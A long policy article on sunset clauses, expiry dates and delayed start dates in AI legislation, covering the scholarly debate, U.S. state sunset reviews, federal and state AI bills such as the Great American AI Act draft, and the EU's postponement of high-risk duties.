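# Sunset clauses and expiry dates in AI legislation

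## What a sunset clause is and the case for using one in AI law

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most statutes stay in force until the legislature repeals them. American legislatures have used sunset clauses for tax cuts, surveillance powers, pandemic relief and barber licensing boards. Some legal scholars and lawmakers now want them in laws on artificial intelligence because AI systems change faster than legislatures usually amend statutes.

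Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the main scholarly analysis of sunset clauses, points out that permanent and temporary laws differ formally only in their default. A legislature can repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, but if it does neither, the permanent law stays in force and the temporary one expires. The default matters a good deal in practice because passing legislation takes effort, and the side that wants to depart from the default has to make that effort.

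### The parts of the clause

Anyone drafting a sunset clause must decide which provisions it covers, when they expire, who reviews the law beforehand, what renewal requires, and what rules apply after a lapse.

The most important feature of a sunset clause in AI law is what it covers. An expiry date can apply to a duty on developers, such as publishing a safety plan, to the public body that supervises them, or to a federal freeze on state AI laws. If the duty expires, developers no longer have to meet it. If the supervisory body expires, the duty may remain with nobody to enforce it. If the freeze expires, states regain their power to regulate, which probably means more regulation.

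The expiry date is usually some years away. In the American states, the interval is typically four to twelve years (Baugus and Bose, *Sunset Legislation in the States*, 2015). Texas agencies come up for review about every twelve years (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature*, 2017). Some clauses use a condition instead of a fixed date. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres call a clause "standard" if the law ends on a set date, such as in 2025, and "conditional" if its end depends on something else, such as the result of an evaluation.

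Legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct the review. They interview board members and people in the trade, examine minutes, accounts and complaint files, and recommend that the legislature keep the law or agency, change it, merge it or let it expire. The recommendation is not binding, and renewal requires an ordinary bill. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process: a member files a sunset bill, committees in both houses hold hearings, the houses vote, and the governor signs it, vetoes it or lets it become law unsigned. A renewal can therefore fail at any stage where an ordinary bill can. Drafters may add other conditions, such as a higher voting threshold or a choice between another fixed period and permanence.

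When a law lapses, the earlier legal position normally returns. An abolished Texas agency may keep operating for a limited time, but not every sunset clause provides for winding up. *After the sunset*, an article on expired laws, argues that a temporary law continues to affect how people comply after enforcement ends.

A review clause, unlike a sunset clause, requires a law to be assessed at set times but leaves it in force if nobody acts on the findings. The results of such reviews vary widely. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, whereas a later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 executive agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated regulatory text 90 percent of the time. Reviews can also stop once the expiry date is removed. Montana dropped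 automatic sunset after 1983 and left it to the governor to pick programs for review, but successive governors have picked none in recent years, according to the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Final Sunset Subcommittee Report*.

### From army budgets to state agencies

Temporary laws in the United States date back to its founding. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist 26* with an argument that advocates of sunset clauses still use. He wrote that legislators would have to reconsider the army at least every two years, and that their opponents would have a regular occasion to raise the alarm. Thomas Jefferson went much further and held that every law and every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. James Madison replied that this would cause instability and a burst of lobbying around each expiry.

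The modern form dates from the 1970s. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, promoted the idea as a check on agencies that had outgrown their purpose. By Gersen's count, half the states soon had such a law. Enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took up a great deal of agencies' and legislators' time and few people could point to any benefits. Congress debated a general sunset law for federal agencies but never passed one. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, put the number of adopting states at about 36 and say that roughly half later repealed or suspended their laws, while Baugus and Bose list only five repeals.

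Gersen distinguished this movement, which was aimed at bureaucracy, from temporary legislation in general, which he viewed more favourably. He recommended temporary laws most strongly for newly recognised risks. He argued that the public and its representatives often overreact to such risks and that it is unrealistic to ask politicians to do nothing, so a temporary law lets them act without a long commitment. He acknowledged that there can also be too little demand for regulation before a risk becomes apparent.

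### Will rules written now misfit?

Two short pieces argue for sunset clauses in AI law. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) appeared in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Gregory Dickinson teaches law at the University of Nebraska, and Kevin Frazier is a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas. Frazier's own essay, in the online digest of a Harvard law and technology journal, is more favourable to sunset clauses. Their argument has four premises: AI capabilities change quickly, so a rule written now will soon fit badly; statutes are hard to repeal, so the bad fit will last; an expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the rule; and legislatures will use the date to weigh the evidence. The argument depends most on the last premise, which has the least support.

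Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, had proposed a blunter version more than a decade earlier. In the Technology Liberation Front's *On Fast Firms, Slow Regulators, Antitrust & the Digital Economy* (2012), he suggested that every new technology law expire 18 months after enactment. He took the figure from Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computers' processing power doubles in about that time. Legislators could re-enact a law only after a cost-benefit analysis and a clear showing of tangible harm or market failure, and conjectural harms would not count. Moore's Law is a weak basis for the deadline, because how fast chips improve has no bearing on how long it takes to find out whether a law works. Eighteen months might not be long enough to write the regulations and bring the first enforcement case. A rule meant to prevent something that has not happened yet could hardly meet Thierer's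 standard for re-enactment.

Dickinson and Frazier offer a better example of misfit. Some bills single out the most advanced AI models by the amount of computation ("compute") used to train them. As proposed, SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York both tied certain duties to a compute threshold meant to cover only the very largest models. But the amount of compute in use keeps rising, so many more models than the drafters intended already exceed the threshold or soon will. Compute may also be a poor proxy for harm.

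Frazier borrows an example from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. American transport regulations require long-haul truckers who stop to set out warning triangles near the vehicle. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this, so a company might end up paying someone to ride along and put out triangles. Regulators had not approved an obvious update, warning lights on the truck itself, and some unions wanted to keep the old rule.

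Both examples show rules that fit poorly, but it is less clear that they show a need for expiry. A stopped truck still has to be visible at night, whether a person or a computer drives it. The rule needs an alternative to triangles, and letting it lapse would only remove the duty, including for trucks with human drivers. Similarly, a legislature can raise a compute threshold, or let an agency adjust it, and keep the duties that depend on it. Frazier could fairly reply that nobody makes such repairs without a deadline, and that the lights would be added when the rule came up for renewal. But that depends on legislators doing careful work at the renewal date.

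Lawmakers can also slow a law's ageing by drafting it with standards instead of rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) contrasts rules, which fix their content in advance, with standards such as reasonable care, which leave the details to whoever decides the later case. Standards still become outdated, though. Dickinson and Frazier note that Congress wrote the 1976 Copyright Act to cover media "now known or later developed", and courts still struggle to apply it to works made with AI.

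### Are statutes too hard to repeal?

Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky". Once a law is in force, firms rearrange their business around it, and a compliance industry develops with an interest in keeping it. A large jurisdiction's mistakes can also spread to other places, since companies often find it easier to follow one strict rule everywhere.

Gersen explains why laws tend to persist by distinguishing two kinds of cost. Enactment costs are the effort of passing a law, and maintenance costs are the effort its supporters later spend fending off attempts to repeal or amend it. Blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing a bill, so a permanent law takes little effort to keep. A temporary law is probably easier to pass at first, but its supporters must bear the enactment costs again at the sunset date. On the other hand, opponents have little reason to attack a three-year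 law in its second year, when they can wait for it to expire. Gersen concludes that neither form has lower costs overall, but that they differ in who bears those costs and when.

The same reasoning applies to lobbying. Suppose a law is worth v a year to an industry that discounts each successive year by a factor δ, which is less than one. A permanent law is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ), while one that expires after n years is worth v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10v and a five-year law about 4.1v, so the industry should spend less to get the temporary one. Anyone who fears that large AI companies will write their own rules therefore has a reason to favour sunset clauses. This argument weakens once renewal becomes likely, and a legislator may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one.

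Figures on how seldom rules end seem to support the premise. Thornton and Timmons searched four decades of state audit records and other reports for occupations that had stopped needing a state licence. They found eight cases, four of which were followed by attempts to bring the licence back. In a field closer to AI, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, proposals and policies on online misinformation from around the world for *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*. Governments, legislatures and courts had repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34 of them, while 282 were in force. The count of 34 may understate how often such rules end, since about a third of the 409 date from 2024 and 2025 and there has been little time to remove them.

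Congress has also repealed laws without needing a sunset clause to end them. It gave the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 a five-year term but repealed it after three. The Bankruptcy Act of 1841 had no expiry date, and Congress repealed it two years later. Repeal may not be so hard when a law is plainly unpopular, which is why Gersen found it puzzling that Hamilton trusted a future legislature to refuse to renew a law but not to repeal one. The obstacles that protect a bad statute from repeal can also stop the renewal of a good one, and protective laws have lapsed this way.

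### Who has to prove what

Dickinson and Frazier say that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof" because the rule expires unless its defenders justify renewal with evidence. They suggest that in AI law, this would make legislators check whether documentation or audit requirements lower risk or only create paperwork.

The first half of the claim is true almost by definition, but the second half confuses two burdens: persuading a majority and producing evidence. Supporters of a lapsing law do have to persuade a majority to act, which is the burden Underhill and Ayres describe. But a majority can act for any reason, and an expiry date alone doesn't require anyone to produce evidence. Underhill and Ayres use the federal tax law of 2017 to show how much the two burdens can differ. Congress set 23 sections lowering individual income taxes to expire in December 2025, but nobody designed those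 dates to test whether the cuts worked. The expiry dates reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and a budget watchdog accused Congress of hiding the true cost, since legislators were likely to renew the cuts.

Frazier concedes a good part of this. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review, but then politics change, the evaluation leaves out critical information, and the temporary law becomes permanent. He also grants that a vague clause causes problems before the law expires. A firm that can't tell whether a law will survive, or what criteria will be used to judge it, doesn't know how much to invest in complying. An AI developer deciding whether to build an audit department for a three-year mandate would face this problem. Frazier thinks better drafting can solve it, with criteria in the statute and independent evaluators, perhaps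 from the new AI centres at law schools. He may be right, but legislators would have to agree on good criteria before anyone knows what the technology will look like at the review.

Promising to revisit a law may not do much to win support for it. Underhill and Ayres gave 1,639 American adults a description of a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients. They randomly varied whether the law had no sunset clause, a standard one or a conditional one, and whether its content leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to back conservative laws that had one, but conservatives did not become more willing to back liberal laws that had one. The participants were members of the public reading short texts in autumn 2019, so the study offers little evidence about how legislators bargain over AI, but it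 does offer evidence against the common assumption that an expiry date makes any law easier to accept.

### Do legislatures weigh the evidence when the date comes?

Gersen argues that, in theory, deciding in stages should improve a law when the first decision was likely to be wrong, because the legislature has at least as much information the second time. He adds an argument that suits AI well, which is that companies often know more than legislators about what is being regulated and have reasons to keep quiet. If the law needs another vote in a few years, legislators can punish companies that misled them. Both arguments assume that legislators use what they learn, and Gersen warns that they may give temporary laws little attention because the laws are temporary. Kysar (2011) rejects the claim that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

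The best available test of sunset clauses comes from the American states, which have spent thousands of hours on sunset reviews. Baugus and Bose collected the outcomes of 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly from official reports from 2005 to 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21 percent. Ohio accounts for 79 of those because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio the share is about 11 percent, and four of the eleven states ended none. Renewal often came with changes. In a small sample of reports, which Baugus and Bose call nonscientific, seven statutes were renewed with significant changes or recommendations and five without, while two ended and one decision was postponed.

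This tally has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the reviews. Baugus and Bose cite one attempt at a comparison, a doctoral thesis by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Regulation can also continue after a board is "ended". Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, but set up a committee under the nursing board to regulate them.

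Thornton and Timmons are more pessimistic. From the audits, they conclude that reviewers rarely recommend ending a licence and that legislatures usually ignore them when they do. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and the legislature kept the licences each time. Maryland's reviewers advised ending the licensing of foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. Thornton and Timmons connect only two of the eight licences that were ended with sunset reviews, those for funeral directors and egg candlers, both in Colorado. They blame the occupations' lobbying power and the cost of the reviews. Licensing is a hard case for sunset review because the few people who gain from a licence are organised, while the many who pay for it barely notice. Some AI rules will be defended by organised groups in the same way, but for others the organised groups will want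 the rule to lapse.

Texas has the best record to set against this, though the figures come from the body that runs the process. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about 7 percent, and abolished another 54 but moved their work elsewhere. The agencies that survive also change a good deal, and 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. In two recent sessions the process also removed 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers, so de-licensing through sunset review is no longer as rare as Thornton and Timmons found it. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission end by declining to pass its sunset bill, and moved the lottery to another agency through a separate act.

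The reviews seem to change agencies far more often than they end them. These changes seem to happen where a permanent, funded staff prepares the case and a bill is certain to come before the legislature. It is less clear whether the evidence is what persuades legislators. Baugus and Bose see the review partly as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature a credible threat against agencies that otherwise answer to the governor. An AI statute with an expiry date but no named reviewer or budget would give the legislature that threat but no funded staff to prepare the case.

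### The authors' own doubts

Dickinson and Frazier discuss sunset clauses alongside retrospective review and sunrise clauses, which hold a law back until a stated condition is met, but they predict that American legislatures probably won't write statutes of this kind. Such statutes require someone to fund evaluators, revisit old choices and explain revisions that look like backtracking, while elections reward visible action.

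Dickinson and Frazier prefer to rely by default on the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames somebody, a court can ask whether the company culpably released a false statement. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, the court can consider defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. Courts work from the facts of an actual failure, so they don't have to guess about next year's models. Dickinson extends this into a general presumption that innovation may proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. The drawback is that courts mostly act after the injury. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts are also slow and sometimes inconsistent, and they would still accept targeted statutes with expiry dates for truly novel, systemic risks.

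That exception is hard to reconcile with their view of legislatures. A legislature too impatient to write a careful sunset clause is unlikely to be more patient when the law comes up for renewal, and they would use temporary statutes for the risks where a careless renewal or lapse would do the most harm.

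## Expiry dates in AI bills and laws, and what happens when they pass

American lawmakers have put expiry dates on duties, oversight programmes and freezes of state law, but few of those dates have arrived. Of the provisions in the table, only California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras has lapsed. The others are state laws still in force or federal proposals that Congress has not passed, so their wording is the main guide to what would happen after they expire.

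| Instrument | Status | What expires | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1215 | Lapsed | Ban on facial recognition in police body cameras | January 1, 2023 | State ban gone; local bans remain |
| Utah, AI Policy Act | In force | Disclosure rules and a state AI office | July 1, 2027 | General consumer-protection law |
| New York, LOADinG Act | In force | Limit on replacing state workers with AI | July 2028 | Civil service law and union contracts |
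| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced September 2025 | Federal testing programme | Seven years after enactment | Developers' duties stay in the text, with no programme to join |
| State-law moratorium of 2025 | Struck from the budget bill, 99–1 | Freeze on most state AI laws | After ten years, later five | States could regulate again |
| Great American AI Act, safety duties | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Transparency and audit duties | Three years after enactment | No federal duties; state law if the freeze has ended too |
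| Great American AI Act, preemption | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Freeze on state laws about AI model development | Three years after enactment | States could regulate again |

### Duties and bans in the states

California's Assembly Bill 1215, which took effect in January 2020, barred police for three years from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras or the footage they record. A 2022 bill would have made the ban permanent and a 2023 bill would have brought it back, but neither became law. Once the ban lapsed, state law no longer stopped police departments from running faces in their body-camera footage through a database, though some cities had bans of their own. Because the ban expired automatically, its opponents only had to block new legislation and did not have to show that facial recognition had become more accurate or less open to abuse.

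Utah's experience is closer to what advocates of sunset clauses hope for. The legislature passed the AI Policy Act in 2024 with a repeal date of May 1, 2025, a year after it took effect. The Act requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office that can give companies temporary relief from regulation while they test products. In 2025 legislators narrowed the disclosure rules and moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027. If the Act lapses then, Utah's general consumer-protection law will still forbid companies to deceive customers, so the gap should be smaller than the one in California.

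New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, regulates how state agencies use automated decision systems and limits their power to replace state workers with AI. Under a deal between the governor and the legislature, that limit expires in July 2028. Agencies could then replace staff as far as civil service law and union contracts allow. To extend the limit, the unions that wanted it will have to win it again, possibly when the software is much better at their members' jobs.

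### A testing programme with an end date

The clearest federal example of an expiring programme is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a system behaves). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

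The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on certification, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. The Secretary would then have to update the plan at least once a year until the programme ended, seven years after enactment. If the department took its full 90 days to start the programme, the first plan would rest on at most nine months of testing, but Congress would later receive about six updates. This is a better use of an expiry date than California's because an official would have to prepare a replacement years in advance, although Congress would not have to vote on the plan.

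The sunset clause ends only "the program", which the bill defines as the testing programme set up under section 5. Section 4, which has no end date, contains the duty to take part, the ban on deployment without compliance and the fines. On a literal reading, a developer in the eighth year could not take part in a programme that no longer existed, so it would be out of compliance and could not lawfully release a new system.

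A court would very likely avoid that result by reading the duty to join as requiring nothing once there was no programme to join. The duty to hand over materials would probably require nothing either, since it covers only what is "necessary to carry out the program". The ban on deployment would then have no practical effect, and developers would go from compulsory testing to no federal testing as soon as the programme ended. The drafters could settle this with one sentence that either ends section 4 along with the programme or moves the duties to another agency.

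Seven years is also a long time to keep a fixed compute threshold, which Dickinson and Frazier expect to become outdated. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. So even with an expiry date, Congress would still have to update the law in the meantime.

### From a ten-year freeze to a three-year one

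A moratorium on state laws is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. States can regulate again once the moratorium lapses, so people who want stricter AI rules prefer a short one. They would usually prefer a safety duty to have a long term or no end date.

Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. Negotiators then proposed five years as a compromise, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the provision.

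Halving the moratorium's term did not address the main objection. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that worker and consumer advocates argued preemption would take away tools states were already using. Under either version, states would have lost those tools on the first day, and the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange. An expiry date limits how long such a loss lasts, but this matters less to people who expect the harm to come soon.

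The next attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combined a shorter freeze with federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Section 121 would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

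In return, AI companies would take on federal duties. Section 111 would require developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish risk information when they release a model and to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Section 112 would require these larger companies to retain licensed independent auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

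### What would lapse after three years

Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal duties would expire along with the freeze, and the bill text confirms it. Sections 111, 112 and 121 each contain the same sunset clause, which takes effect three years after enactment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office mentions the three-year limit only for preemption, so anyone relying on it would think the safety duties were permanent.

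If all three sections lapsed together, federal law would no longer require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits. The government could still pursue fines for earlier violations, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law unless that law provides otherwise. The draft requires companies and auditors to keep audit records for at least five years, but the section that imposes this duty would expire after three. The same section gives auditors immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have audited, and it is unclear whether an auditor could rely on that immunity in a suit brought after the section lapsed.

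States would regain their power on the same day. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the freeze to most affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whose transparency rules closely resemble the draft's. A preempted state law normally stays on the books, so these laws would probably become enforceable again unless the states had repealed them, though the draft has no clause confirming this. New state rules could take longer. The draft would forbid states to "establish" laws on model development during the freeze, which might stop them from passing one in advance to take effect on the expiry date. Texas's legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so Texas could take many months to replace a lapsed federal rule.

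A complete lapse would therefore leave developers in those three states with rules to follow, whereas no state rule replaced California's facial recognition ban when it ended. The country would lose the parts of the draft states would struggle to reproduce, such as federal licensing of auditors and detailed federal regulations.

Congress could also renew one section without the others. If it reauthorised only the freeze, states would remain unable to regulate AI development, and the federal duties offered in exchange would be gone. That would resemble the 2025 moratorium but be narrower. If it reauthorised only the duties, companies would face both federal and state rules. The sponsors could write a single sunset clause under which all three sections continue or end together. A later Congress could still separate them by ordinary legislation, but would have to do so openly.

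The Commerce Department's power to write regulations under section 111 has its own three-year expiry date, except for minor corrections. If Congress extended the section but overlooked that date, the transparency duties would continue, but the department could no longer update the regulations that define them. The draft's whistleblower protection, in section 113, has no expiry date, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law. If sections 111 and 112 lapsed, a company that stopped publishing its safety plan would no longer be violating them, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

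### Would Congress know enough to decide?

If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint its director. The center would then have to write regulations, take public comments and license auditors in time for the largest developers to retain them by January 1, 2028.

The center's first annual report to Congress is also due that day. It is supposed to assess incidents and audits, suggest updated definitions and identify gaps in the center's powers, but it could contain little about audits because they would have barely begun. The second report, due on January 1, 2029, might cover two rounds of audits. The third would be due on the day the law expired. Congress would probably have to decide on renewal with only one report that contained much audit evidence, though it could also request the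 audit findings directly.

The short term may also discourage people from founding the audit firms. Auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they would need staff who can judge the most advanced developers' safety measures. Anyone starting such a firm would have about two years of guaranteed demand. Section 301 of the same draft would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035, so the sponsors were evidently willing to give an established arrangement a much longer term than the new safety duties.

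### Three years as a bargaining term

The sponsors have offered little explanation for choosing three years. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte speaks of a clear federal framework that promotes innovation and protects Americans, while Trahan speaks of accountability for the most powerful systems. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, comes closest to defending the expiry date, saying that the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve". The Future of Privacy Forum quotes the sponsors as saying that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", although the bill's central provisions end after three years.

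According to Broadband Breakfast, the sponsors paired preemption with mandatory transparency and audits, and cut the freeze from ten years to three, to make the trade acceptable. That fits the account in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, and that Trahan agreed after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In exchange, Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal rules.

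Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He objects partly to its scope. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its label. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. By that reasoning, the freeze could apply to child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock would accept a freeze limited to state laws on catastrophic risk.

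His other objection is about timing, and a three-year limit does not answer it. He expects AI risks to grow and become harder to deny, so that states could pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that they could not have passed in 2026. The freeze would cover those years. States could legislate again when it lapsed, but they would have gone without new rules during the period that worried him most.

Bullock also fears that the draft would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, because Congress finds it much harder than the states to pass AI laws. But under the sunset clauses, the freeze and the duties will both end on schedule if Congress cannot pass another AI law. The framework would last indefinitely only if Congress kept renewing it without improving it, which is possible, since renewing a text that companies already follow is easier than negotiating a new one.

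The parts of the draft he values most would expire too, which is a greater difficulty for his position. He argues that the federal government needs to build expertise before a crisis, and that it cannot realistically do so in days or months. He particularly values the power to write detailed regulations, without which companies can satisfy transparency laws with vague documents. Three years is probably long enough to hire people and write the first regulations, but the powers would then lapse just as the staff had learned to use them. An amendment that kept the duties and let the freeze expire would meet both of his concerns, though Obernolte's side would lose much of what it gained from the bargain.

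Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over preemption. Bullock reports that a House Democratic commission on AI thought the bill fell short of "the enormity of the moment".

On July 23, 2026, the same six sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the draft's framework. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises "a uniform national standard" on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, and mentions no expiry date. The freeze appears narrower than the draft's. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers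 concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, which is close to the limit Bullock had asked for. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

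## Delayed start dates and statutory deadlines in AI law

Many lawmakers give an AI law a delayed effective date, a calendar date after enactment when its duties begin, so that companies can prepare and the regulator can hire staff. If preparations fall behind, the duties start anyway unless the legislature votes to move the date.

A sunrise clause makes a law's duties start when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date. The condition might be that the regulator has enough staff to enforce the law. If preparations fall behind, the duties start later without legislators having to vote for a delay.

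Statutes often set deadlines for officials too. S. 2938, for example, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its testing programme. The most important of these deadlines are for the detailed rules or technical standards that make a duty workable. If an agency misses one, companies are usually still bound by the duty. They may have to follow a vaguely worded statute, ask a court for more time or hope that the regulator will be lenient.

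Duties that depend on a later document can go unimplemented for years. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, suggest tracing each commitment in AI policy to the statute, budget line or agency rule needed to carry it out, since it may not exist yet. They cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing anything, so the true share could be higher.

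### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. The heaviest ones apply to "high-risk" systems. Duties for uses the Act lists by name, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, were to start on August 2, 2026. Duties for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, were to start on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, moved the first date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2, 2028.

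The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for checking systems before sale, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because the AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet them. The duties could have applied without standards, but each company would have had to work out for itself what was enough and defend its answer to a regulator.

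The European Commission proposed the postponement on November 19, 2025. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the list of regulated products. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on July 27, only six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Until that summer, a company had to choose between paying for a compliance programme it might not need for another 16 months and relying on a vote that had not yet happened.

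The Commission had first proposed something close to a sunrise clause. The high-risk duties would have begun a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates that are now law. The Parliament and the Council kept the dates and dropped the condition. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to amend the Act again or let the duties start without them.

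The delay is hard to reconcile with the preamble's promise to help with compliance "without reducing the level of protection", because it gives employers, for example, another 16 months to use hiring systems that nobody has had to test or document under the Act. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they mostly help people after something has gone wrong. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, some of which may stay in use for years.

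The delay also affects incentives, because companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. Industry experts help write the standards, so some of the firms that benefit from a postponement also influence how quickly the standards are finished. An extension takes away some of the pressure to finish, though that doesn't mean anyone stalled on purpose.

Lawmakers postponed only some of the Act's duties. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the transparency duties still applied from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban took effect on December 2, 2026, a little over four months after the Omnibus itself. When preparation runs late, it is sensible for a legislature to delay only the duties that depend on the unfinished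 work.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but said he was worried about its effect on the industry. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, which gave the state about 20 months to amend the law before they took effect.

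The first attempt to change Colorado's AI law failed when an amending bill died at the end of the 2025 session, as Draplin (2025) reports in *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*. Hours before the session ended, Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other Democrats had asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. In a special session that August, the legislature delayed it only until June 30, 2026.

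On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case. Weiser, whose office would have enforced the law, agreed to a pause. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), Weiser told the court that his office would not make rules until the legislative session ended and would not enforce the law until the rules were finished.

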